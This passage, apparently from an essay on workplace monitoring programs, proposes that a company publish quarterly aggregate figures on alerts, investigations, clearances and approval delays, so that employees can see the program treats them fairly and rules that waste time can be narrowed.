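Employees also need evidence that the program treats people fairly. Each quarter, a company could tell them how many alerts its analysts examined, how many led to an investigation, how many investigations cleared the employee, and how long people waited for approvals. In a company of 5,000, these totals would identify almost nobody. If they showed that a rule had taken up 20 people's worth of time and never stopped a bad request, the company would have a good reason to narrow the rule, though it might still have deterred someone.
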